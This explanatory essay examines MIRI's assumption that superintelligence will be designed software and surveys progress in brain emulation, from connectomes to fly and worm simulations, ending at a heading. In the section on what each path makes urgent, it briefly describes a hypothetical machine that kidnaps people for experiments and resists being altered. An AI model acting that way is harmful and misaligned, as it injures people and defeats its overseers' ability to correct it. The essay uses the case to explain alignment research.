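# Designing safe AI from scratch or copying the brain: why some alignment research assumes that superintelligence will be designed software

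## The assumption that superintelligence will be designed software

A superintelligence is an AI system that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. None exists yet, so people who work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend) have to assume something about how the first one will be created. People might write it as a program, an automatic training process might produce it, or it might be a computer copy of a human brain. For much of the 2010s, most alignment research assumed that people would design it as a program.

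The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, stated this assumption in an account of its approach published on 27 July 2015 (MIRI 2015). Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the institute would concentrate on scenarios in which smarter-than-human machine intelligence first appears in "de novo software systems", meaning AI programs built as new software and not copied from a particular brain. The alternative he named was brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail and so behaves as that brain does.

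Soares gave two reasons for this assumption. It seemed difficult to complete a brain emulation before someone reverse-engineered the brain's algorithms (worked out what its parts do and why) and used them in a software system. He also expected any highly reliable AI system to need "at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency".

### A forecast and a requirement

The two reasons appear in one sentence, but they are different kinds of claims. The claim about reverse engineering is a forecast of which technology will arrive first. Neuroscience provides relevant evidence, such as how fast brain mapping is progressing and how much software developers could learn from an incomplete brain model. The forecast will have been wrong if someone runs a working copy of a human brain before software reaches a comparable level.

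The claim about components is a requirement, and it does not predict what people will build. Whatever technology arrives first, a system that deserves great trust must contain parts that people designed to be safe and open to inspection. This applies to a brain emulation as much as to software, and it implies that an emulation left exactly as scanned would not be highly reliable. A company could build a superintelligence without any such parts, and the requirement would imply only that nobody should trust the result.

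Soares needed both the forecast and the requirement to justify a programme devoted to software that people design. The forecast alone would justify studying whichever kind of software seemed most likely to come first, including software that nobody understands. The requirement alone would justify research on designed components even if brain emulations were certain to come first, since somebody would have to add those components later.

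Soares also hedged heavily. He introduced each reason with "in part because" and said only that completing an emulation first "seems" difficult. The requirement covers some components, but he did not specify which ones or how many. In the next sentence he called it "quite plausible that early superintelligent systems will not be human-designed software", so a critic who shows only that this may happen is not disagreeing with him. He also strongly endorsed research on the risks of the other paths. He described the focus on designed software as a specialising assumption that let a small group take on one portion of a large problem. MIRI had three researchers at the time, as he noted in the copy of *MIRI's Approach* that he posted to a discussion forum.

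Soares did not list the components he had in mind, but a discussion from October 2013 gives a better idea of what people at MIRI thought. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the parts of an AI by how much damage an error in them could do. He thought the parts that modify the system itself or directly choose its policies need rigour, because a mistake there could permanently distort the system's purpose. He was "basically happy" to include a vision module that used a well-understood statistical learning algorithm and made no policy decisions. Yudkowsky also thought someone might be able to take useful pieces from a big conglomerate AI and put them into a safe design, but probably could not add a safe design to the finished conglomerate.

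Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, added that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI's leaders thought a careful project would have to build designed AI, but they did not think it would happen by default.

Two machine-learning researchers in the discussion were unconvinced. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. In his view, building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but much more effort to persuade people to build that way. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI with opaque perceptual systems would necessarily be dangerous, and asked why the system's overall goals should matter at the lowest level of processing. Yudkowsky's tolerance for the vision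 module partly addresses Amodei's objection. The disagreement with Steinhardt is harder to resolve because it depends on whether anyone can make a powerful system safe after building it, and in 2013 nobody had a powerful system to test this on.

### Three ways to make a powerful AI

People design software by working out the algorithms and writing them as code, and they know what each part does because they put it there. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* (2011) calls the result "transparent AI", meaning AI whose programmers write the code explicitly and largely understand it. The draft contrasts this with "opaque AI", such as a messy collection of modules that different teams wrote for different purposes. One reader objected that transparency is a sliding scale with a good deal of "black magic" in the middle. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the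 word "designed", since programmers who understand most of a program may still be surprised by how its parts interact.

The vocabulary of training comes from the brain. A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron's spikes make another neuron more or less likely to spike, and some synapses have a stronger effect than others. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses for one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and the rules that govern these changes, called the brain's update rules, make learning and memory possible.

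An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this and drops most of the biology. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (which plays roughly the part of a synapse's strength), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, $b$ is one more adjustable number, and $f$ might just replace negative sums with zero. Large models have many billions of weights, too many for anyone to choose by hand.

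Training chooses them. The developers define a loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next in a text. The weights start out random. The computer runs some examples and works out the gradient $\nabla L$, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

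$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the computer takes an enormous number of these steps. Elmore's *AI is found, not designed* describes the end point as a minimum, where every small change to the weights would make the network perform worse. Developers of large models often stop well before a true minimum. The paper compares the process to natural selection, which is also a local search, and neither process requires anybody to understand the solution it reaches.

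People still lay out a trained network's units, define its loss, write its training loop and select its data, but the code they write is short compared with the network that training produces. Jacob Cannell, replying to Soares under *MIRI's Approach*, wrote that the complexity of the result is "automatically generated" and that the part developers have to write and manage is vastly simpler.

To copy a brain, technicians would preserve it, slice it thinly, and photograph the slices under microscopes. Software would then trace the connections between neurons, and a large computer would run the resulting network with a model of how each type of neuron behaves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined this procedure in 2014 in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*.

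Brain-inspired AI falls between designing and copying. It is software that uses algorithms learned from the brain without copying any individual brain. Bostrom lists it as a separate path. It is the important case for Soares's forecast because he expects it to arrive before a finished emulation, and it still counts as de novo software.

### Simulation and emulation

A program that copies a brain must reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its owner's behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues use the distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom drew in 2008. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the outputs of the original but may produce them by any internal means. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes and effects, at a chosen level of biological detail.

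Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory from the copied circuits or find none. This is a thought experiment, and the fabrication is a prediction, but the argument behind it is sound. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages, and training on those pages cannot identify the right one.

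That argument implies a limit on how well text can reproduce one person, but not on how capable a model can become. A network trained on the writing of millions of people may sound human and outperform most people while working internally in a way no brain does. Even if its conversation closely resembles a person's, it is a trained network, not a copy of a brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how faithful it is. A model counts as an emulation based on which internal mechanisms it reproduces, but its faithfulness depends on how closely its predictions match measurements of the living brain, so an emulation can still be inaccurate.

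### Where trained networks fit

Soares's paragraph uses "de novo software" and "human-designed software" interchangeably. He added that MIRI did not distinguish further between types of AI software. The difference was easy to overlook when comparing software with brain copies, but a trained network is de novo software and is not human-designed in any detailed sense. Soares has since strongly emphasized that point. He and Yudkowsky titled the second chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* describes modern AIs as code, but unlike traditional handcrafted software.

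The strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained networks, and no one has emulated a human brain. Software is therefore far ahead of brain emulation, as the forecast implied, but this lead does not support the requirement. It does not make trained networks highly reliable, and it is not evidence that they could become so without designed components.

### What each path makes urgent

The choice of path matters to researchers because it changes which problems they need to solve. If people write the AI, the pressing problem is to specify exactly what it should do. Soares took this view in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015): "If you want compassion, you have to program it in." Suppose programmers build an extremely intelligent machine that carries out whatever plan it predicts will lead to a future without cancer. The shortest such plan might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting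 any attempt to alter the machine, since alteration would slow the work. Even if the machine understood what its makers meant, it would still carry out the plan, because its program doesn't rank plans by their intentions.

Developers do not write a goal into a trained network. They write a loss function and train the network to do well on it. The pressing questions are then what the weights compute and whether good behaviour in training carries over to conditions that training did not cover.

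A faithful emulation would start with whatever compassion the copied person had. The concerns would instead be how accurate the copy is, whom to copy, and how the copy's values might change once it can modify itself. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that psychology and psychiatry could help screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Such methods would be of little use with a program that has no human psychology.

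Progress on one of these sets of problems may not carry over to another. For example, a perfect formal language for goals does not help a team that cannot write goals into its network. The Conversation article adds a consideration separate from both of Soares's reasons. Bostrom did not know which path would come first, but he thought working from first principles was more desirable because it would be more likely to force the programmers to understand deeply what they were making. He compared it to working out exam answers yourself instead of copying a classmate's. This would be a reason to want designed AI even if it were the least likely kind to arrive.

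MIRI held the assumption most explicitly, but many others shared it. Eth observed in 2017 that most alignment research concerned an AI programmed from the ground up, and that comparatively few people had studied the other paths. Working from this assumption, MIRI looked for problems that researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", such as how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. It then applied three filters, keeping only problems that were tractable, uncrowded and critical. A problem was tractable if mathematicians could make progress on it at once, and uncrowded if ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it along the way. It was critical if people could not safely hand it to a machine before solving it themselves, since an unreliable reasoner is a poor choice for designing reliable ones. *Agent Foundations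 for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called program verification, the use of proofs to check that code does what it should, "absolutely crucial" to extremely reliable programs, but left it off the agenda mainly because an active community was already studying it. Soares thought the filters were usually uncontroversial. He expected people to argue over the question that generated the problems, and over his claim that answers to it would help make later AI software safer whatever its architecture.

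## How a brain would be copied into a computer, and how far this has got

Soares's forecast depends on how hard it is to finish a brain emulation. Researchers first record the activity of an animal's neurons while it is alive. They then slice its preserved brain and trace the wiring to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Modellers use the recordings and the connectome to set the numbers in their equations for the neurons. Once the network runs, they may connect it to a simulated body, and they compare what it does with what the animal did.

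Researchers have carried out each of these steps on some animal. They have not yet taken one animal's whole brain through all of them.

### The 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop where neuroscientists, brain-scanning experts and computing specialists discussed what an emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) turned the results into a roadmap. Much of it concerns how much biological detail the model needs, because that determines how finely the brain must be scanned and how large a computer is needed. It adapts a scale of eleven levels of detail from John Fiala, one of the participants. Five of the levels show the range, with computing power given in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) for a human brain running at normal speed.

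| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's changing state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of many chemicals inside each neuron | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ |
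| 10 | The position of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Levels 4 and 5 need about the same memory, but level 5 needs ten thousand times as much computing. Level 5 divides each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and updates all of them ten thousand times a second. In an informal poll at the workshop, the necessary detail was estimated at levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. For levels 4 to 6, the consensus was that microscopes would have to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. These were expert guesses, and the right level is still unknown.

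The plan also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level the details stop mattering. Someone can predict what a computer program will do from the bits in memory without tracking the electric currents in the chip, because the details of the currents make no difference to the bits. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies do affect large ones. An emulation is feasible only if the brain has such a level well above single molecules, and Sandberg and Bostrom said the project would fail without one.

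They also ranked levels of success. The lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines them, none of which they counted as an emulation. Next comes a model that produces basic brain activity of the right kind, such as waking or deep sleep, then one with the full range of behaviour and learning of its species, and then one that resembles a particular brain more than it resembles any other. They set aside the levels above these, which concern consciousness and personal identity. The ranking is useful because people have described very different achievements as emulating a fly.

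In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate brain. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

### Recording the living brain

Recording has to come first because the later steps destroy the brain. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the numbers in their equations and the rest to test the finished model.

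An electrode next to a neuron can pick up every spike, but electrodes reach few neurons. During brain surgery, one high-density probe recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Optical methods reach far more. Researchers modify an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron is active, and they film the glow. They often film only one to thirty frames a second, and in many types of neuron this method misses individual spikes. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough to capture individual spikes. One team used them to film 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva more than 200 times a second, but reported data from only one fish.

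Small animals are not always easier to record. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and the best recordings cover about half of them. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that current tracking software can't follow. The essay is a more personal account of the research in the 2025 review that Schons led with Zanichelli.

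In a mouse, scattered light limits this kind of filming to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record every neuron in a mouse, and they expect that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will never be feasible. Modellers of large brains would therefore have to work out what most neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

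### Slicing, imaging and tracing

Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. The greyscale images show the outline of every cell but very little about which proteins and signalling chemicals are present.

Expansion microscopy is a newer method that does both. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells and stretches the tissue with it. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, but after a sixteenfold expansion it can resolve details originally about 20 nanometres apart. One group used this method to image about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours, well enough to trace all the neurons in it. Fluorescent antibodies can also mark particular proteins in the expanded tissue. Nobody has used the method at that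 resolution on a whole mammalian brain.

Software then traces the neurons. It makes split errors, where it breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it joins two neurons into one. People have to find and fix these errors. For FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, this took 33 person-years for about 140,000 neurons. An early reconstruction of 120 fly neurons had taken 11.2 hours per neuron, and better software cut this to about 19 minutes. Mouse neurons are much larger and have more branches, and according to Schons one can take 40 hours or more.

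Two recent developments may reduce this labour. Google Research trained a program called PATHFINDER on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It scores whether a proposed join between fragments would give a plausible neuron, and Schons says it reduced human proofreading eightyfold. The nonprofit E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, so that software can match fragments of the same cell across a gap. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with single-colour methods.

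| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | About ten complete maps | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished in 2025 | 70,000 to 80,000, about once a second |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Neurons in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, twice a second |
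| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 |

The cubic millimetre of human tissue came from surgery on an epilepsy patient. The software found about 16,000 cells in it, and people had fully checked 104 of them when the team released the data.

A finished human connectome would be surprisingly small. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so naming the neurons at both ends of a synapse takes 74. Another 26 or so could record the synapse's strength, its type and where on the receiving neuron it sits. That makes about 100 bits per synapse, and with 170 trillion synapses the sum is:

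$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 100 \text{ bits} = 1.7 \times 10^{16} \text{ bits} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

This is roughly 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. Adding a thousand bits of settings for every neuron would increase the total by less than 1%. Fiala reached nearly the same total in 2007 with a similar calculation, which Sandberg and Bostrom include in their roadmap. The synapse count is the least certain number. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the highest would give about 12 petabytes.

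Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times the size of the map that software would extract from them. Compression has shrunk such images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, but even that reduction would leave more than 15 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes).

### What a connectome costs

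John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of *C. elegans*, in 1986. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images. The project took 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, in 2025 prices, it cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

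This decline does not directly apply to mammals, because a fish larva's neurons are small. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. To keep the total under a billion dollars, a mouse connectome would have to cost about $10 per neuron and a human one about a cent per neuron.

No mouse connectome exists, so all cost figures are projections. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project might take 17 years. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be possible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels and PATHFINDER.

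Proofreading made up at least 96% of the Wellcome estimate, so the lower price depends mostly on software taking over that work. An eightyfold saving on $7 billion to $21 billion would still leave proofreading costing roughly $90 million to $260 million. That fits better with another estimate in the same essay, where Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions. Reaching $100 million seems to require the new methods to do better together than PATHFINDER does alone, and nobody has tried them together on a whole mouse brain.

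Actual projects are still much smaller. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. One of its projects, led by the Allen Institute for Brain Science, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole, with two 91-beam electron microscopes. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. Schons extrapolates from the mouse that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

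### Worm and zebrafish models

A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is or how a neuron responds to its inputs, so modellers have to get that information elsewhere. This is hard even for the worm, whose wiring has been available since 1986 and whose neurons are few enough to simulate on a home computer.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, set out to model the worm from its ion channels up to its movements. Few electrical measurements of worm neurons existed, so the volunteers filled the gaps with values from other species. Their simulated worm can crawl, but for a long time its nervous system sent signals to its body without receiving any from its senses.

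BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a simulated brain, body and environment in a feedback loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, inside a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body moves through a simulated fluid, and the neurons respond to a chemical that attracts the worm. The model moves towards the chemical in a zigzag, as a real worm does.

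Some of the model's numbers come from measurement and some from fitting. The team checked its equations against electrical recordings from five neurons and extended them to the others by functional group. A computer adjusted the strengths of the connections, which the team had not measured, until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together as it does in the recorded ones. The model reproduces one behaviour, chosen in advance, and covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

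Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary neural networks, without modelling the biology, on recordings from 284 worms to predict how the worms' neural activity would continue. The best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. With one type of network, every doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From this trend they estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation and not an emulation, because nothing inside the network corresponds to the worm's own neurons.

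Researchers working on zebrafish are trying to map the wiring and record the activity of the same brain. Until now, modellers have usually had to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity. A group from Harvard, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for about two hours while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026.

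### The fruit fly

The fly has produced the strongest evidence that wiring alone can predict a good deal. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from FlyWire. They used a standard simplified neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $V_i$ that drifts back to a resting value unless input pushes it up:

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = (V_{\text{rest}} - V_i) + g_i$$

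When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back, and $g_i$ is the input from other neurons, which fades quickly. Each spike from a neuron $j$ changes $g_i$ by

$$W \times A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$ in the connectome, with a minus sign if $j$ is a type of neuron that inhibits others. Every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage, the same threshold and the same timing. The team took these values from earlier studies, and $W$, one number for the whole brain, was the only one they fitted. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

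They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and did the same in living flies, using genetic methods and light. They also compared the model with recordings of neural activity. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. One prediction that was new to biologists was that a type of taste neuron known as Ir94e inhibits feeding. In a companion study, the model helped identify two circuits that make a walking fly stop.

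The result is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but its scope is narrow. Most of the predictions concern feeding and antennal grooming, both well-studied responses to a simple stimulus. The grooming tests are more demanding, since the team had fitted $W$ to feeding. The model also lacks the constant activity of a living brain, because its neurons stay silent unless something drives them. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, list a fly model with normal background activity as future work. The model therefore falls short of even the first level that Sandberg and Bostrom rank as a real emulation, which must produce ongoing activity like that of a waking or sleeping brain.

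Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They fixed its connections from partial connectomes and trained the remaining parameters on film clips until the model could detect movement. Its neurons came to respond as the matching neurons do in real flies. As a control, which many demonstrations lack, the team altered the wiring or swapped which synapses excite and which inhibit. The model then did much worse, so the wiring was contributing something that training could not easily replace.

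A simulated fly brain also needs a simulated body before anyone can compare its behaviour with a real fly's. The NeuroMechFly project built one with 65 segments from X-ray scans. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built another, which walks, flies, turns sharply and keeps its height over uneven ground. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained partly on recordings of real flies. The network includes none of a fly's wiring, so a virtual fly can move convincingly without a copy of a fly's brain.

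In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a computer model of a fly brain in a simulated body. The conclusions we can draw from such a demonstration depend on how much of the movement comes from the copied wiring and how much from the software that turns brain activity into steps.

Janelia's newer connectome of a male fly makes that software less necessary. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes both the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings. FlyWire covers only the brain. Other teams had mapped nerve cords, but from different flies, so modellers linking brain and body had to match one animal's brain to another's cord or write the link by hand.

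The male fly connectome prompted a wave of hobbyist videos in 2026, in which it appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run the shooting game Doom, act in Minecraft and control a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault, who writes a newsletter on neuroscience and AI, examined the code behind as many of these videos as possible and found that most did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been over-trained on one song and could not play others, and its maker admitted that it made little use of visual input.

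In other projects, people trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or used gradient training to change the connectome's connection strengths. Enough training of either kind can produce the desired behaviour from almost any network, so the fly's wiring becomes, in Mineault's words, "beside the point". The makers could check whether the wiring matters by scrambling the connections and training again. If the scrambled network plays just as well, the connectome contributed nothing.

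Mineault enjoyed the craze and thinks some real science may come out of it, but says "we have not uploaded flies". Getting an intact connectome to sense, decide and move a body remains a research problem. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported an estimate that fully emulating the zebrafish and the fly could take another three to eight years.

### Mouse cortex and human-scale simulations

Modellers of mammal brains have to guess most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project, which began before large connectomes existed, built a model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. Its software placed realistically shaped neurons in a virtual volume, connected them where their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the density of synapses matched the measurements. The model's activity resembled a living rat's, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its connections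 were realistic only in a statistical sense. Different settings can also produce similar activity, so the resemblance does not show that the model has the right mechanism.

The Allen Institute built a model of one column of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, about 52,000 of them simulated in detail. The modellers used measurements from that area and adjusted the connections until the firing patterns matched recordings. Independent experiments later supported some of the model's predictions about the wiring but not others. A later team had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to make the model agree with electrical measurements.

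Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network can predict how individual neurons will respond to films that were not in its training data, and it is among the most successful models of mouse cortex. It is not an emulation, because it reproduces the neurons' responses without copying their wiring.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. Lu and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and about 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. The widely quoted figure of 1/120 of real speed comes from the slower end of that range. According to Schons, the run covered about five minutes of brain time. The processors spent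 much of their time waiting for messages from one another, which slowed the model more than the arithmetic did.

The neurons in this model are simple, and nobody has mapped the wiring it is meant to represent. The team scanned a person's brain with MRI in blocks 3 millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. A second type of scan, which follows the paths of nerve fibres, gave the probability that any two blocks are connected. The connections between individual neurons are guesses constrained by these probabilities. The model also has fewer than 600 synapses per neuron on average, and Schons estimates that the real number is five to ten times as high.

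The team tuned the model to match a person's brain scans, which measure slow changes in blood oxygen, and reached a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted how people rated the emotional content of pictures, with a correlation of about 0.66. These results show that a computer can run a network of this size and that the network can be tuned to match coarse measurements of brain activity. They are very weak evidence about whether the model's neurons behave like that person's neurons. An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on a Japanese supercomputer, and also had to use connections generated from statistics.

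The first successful emulation of a human brain may not copy any particular person. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many people to get enough coverage. The result would be a generic human brain without anyone's memories or personality, which Sandberg and Bostrom rank one step below a copy of an individual.

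## Whether a brain can be copied without understanding it

Soares expected someone to work out the brain's algorithms before anyone finished an emulation. That is very likely if a working emulation requires understanding those algorithms, because whoever finished one would already know enough to write the software. But people might be able to copy a brain without understanding it, as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. In that case, the emulation could come first.

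### Why the parts might be enough

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that, to copy a brain, modellers need only a database of its low-level details and the local rules that carry it from one moment's state to the next. In their view, modellers could know how a patch of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is wired that way. They could even describe every part of the brain completely without knowing how the parts produce intelligence. In their example, the brain might tie the features of a concept together by making the relevant neurons fire in step. A model with the right neurons and connections would reproduce this rhythm even if its builders didn't know that it mattered.

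Copying a brain without understanding it would save researchers a great deal of work. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) notes that Sandberg put the chance of a brain emulation by 2064 at 50%. Mandelbaum considers the chance of coming near a full understanding of the brain by then infinitesimal, but doubts that the shortcut works, because that depends on which properties of a brain matter. If only the wiring matters, copying a brain is a very large engineering project, but if the chemistry matters too, it is much less clear what technicians would have to record.

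In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the properties needed to copy a brain should be easy to separate from the rest. The brain's primary function, he writes, is to turn incoming signals into changes of state and outgoing signals, and evolution shaped it to do this robustly and efficiently. He therefore expects the physical variables that carry signals to be mostly isolated from the far more numerous ones that don't, with spikes especially easy to tell apart. Engineers have already built working artificial ears and eyes, and Hanson expects the same of artificial brains. He argues that because each brain cell is small and has limited complexity, people should eventually be able to read its signals and state from a detailed scan, and that a model reproducing every cell's signal processing would reproduce the whole brain's. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading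 without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023) quotes Hanson's passage at length and argues against it.

Hanson's argument is stronger as a claim about what is possible than about what will happen soon, since his deadline for understanding the cells is "within a millennium at the most". Artificial ears and eyes are also weaker evidence than they seem. An artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain, which can adapt to crude input, but an emulation has no living brain to make up for its errors. A brain could also be robust without keeping its signal processing separate from its slow chemistry, since evolution could have made that chemistry part of the processing.

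David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known online as davidad, makes a more specific argument based on speed in the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), which discusses his plan for emulating humans before 2040. People react quickly, so their individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time chemicals can't diffuse much farther than the gap at a synapse, so everything else that matters must be electrical. Voltage differences in brain tissue exist only across cell membranes, so all the processing behind a thought must happen in membranes and synapses. Modellers could therefore ignore most of what goes on inside the cell, including gene regulation.

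Dalrymple expects that copying a brain would take more than a connectome. Proteins in a neuron's membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones and start and stop spikes, and he thinks dozens of very different kinds will matter. A scan would have to measure how densely each kind covers each part of each neuron. He estimated about a 70% chance that these proteins would hold up the project and about a 30% chance that glia (brain cells other than neurons) would.

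The speed argument shows that slow chemistry can't take part in a quick thought, but that chemistry could still determine how the same neuron responds an hour later.

### Two kinds of source code

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who tries to work out the brain's algorithms, explains the disagreement by imagining the program that each approach would produce. Copying a brain without understanding it would produce a gigantic list. A typical entry would give a neuron's number, its measured properties, the other neurons it connects to and the type of each synapse. Nothing in the list would explain what any neuron was for.

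The program Byrnes expects would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning project. People could read its learning algorithms, and its variables would have sensible names such as "value function" or "prediction error vector". The scan of a particular person would supply the learned data, huge tables of numbers containing that person's memories, beliefs and desires. Nobody could read those tables, but people would understand the algorithms that had filled them and would keep changing those algorithms.

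Both approaches start with a human connectome. Byrnes considers producing one the hard, slow and expensive step, and he wants people to do it. Understanding matters when the first simulation goes wrong, as it surely will. People who know what a circuit does can work out whether the scan missed something important and go back to measure it. People who copied the circuit without understanding it can see that the model disagrees with the data, but not which of its many entries is wrong.

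Byrnes would prefer the unreadable list if he thought it could work, because outsiders could not easily modify it into something more powerful.

### Circuits that were hard to rebuild

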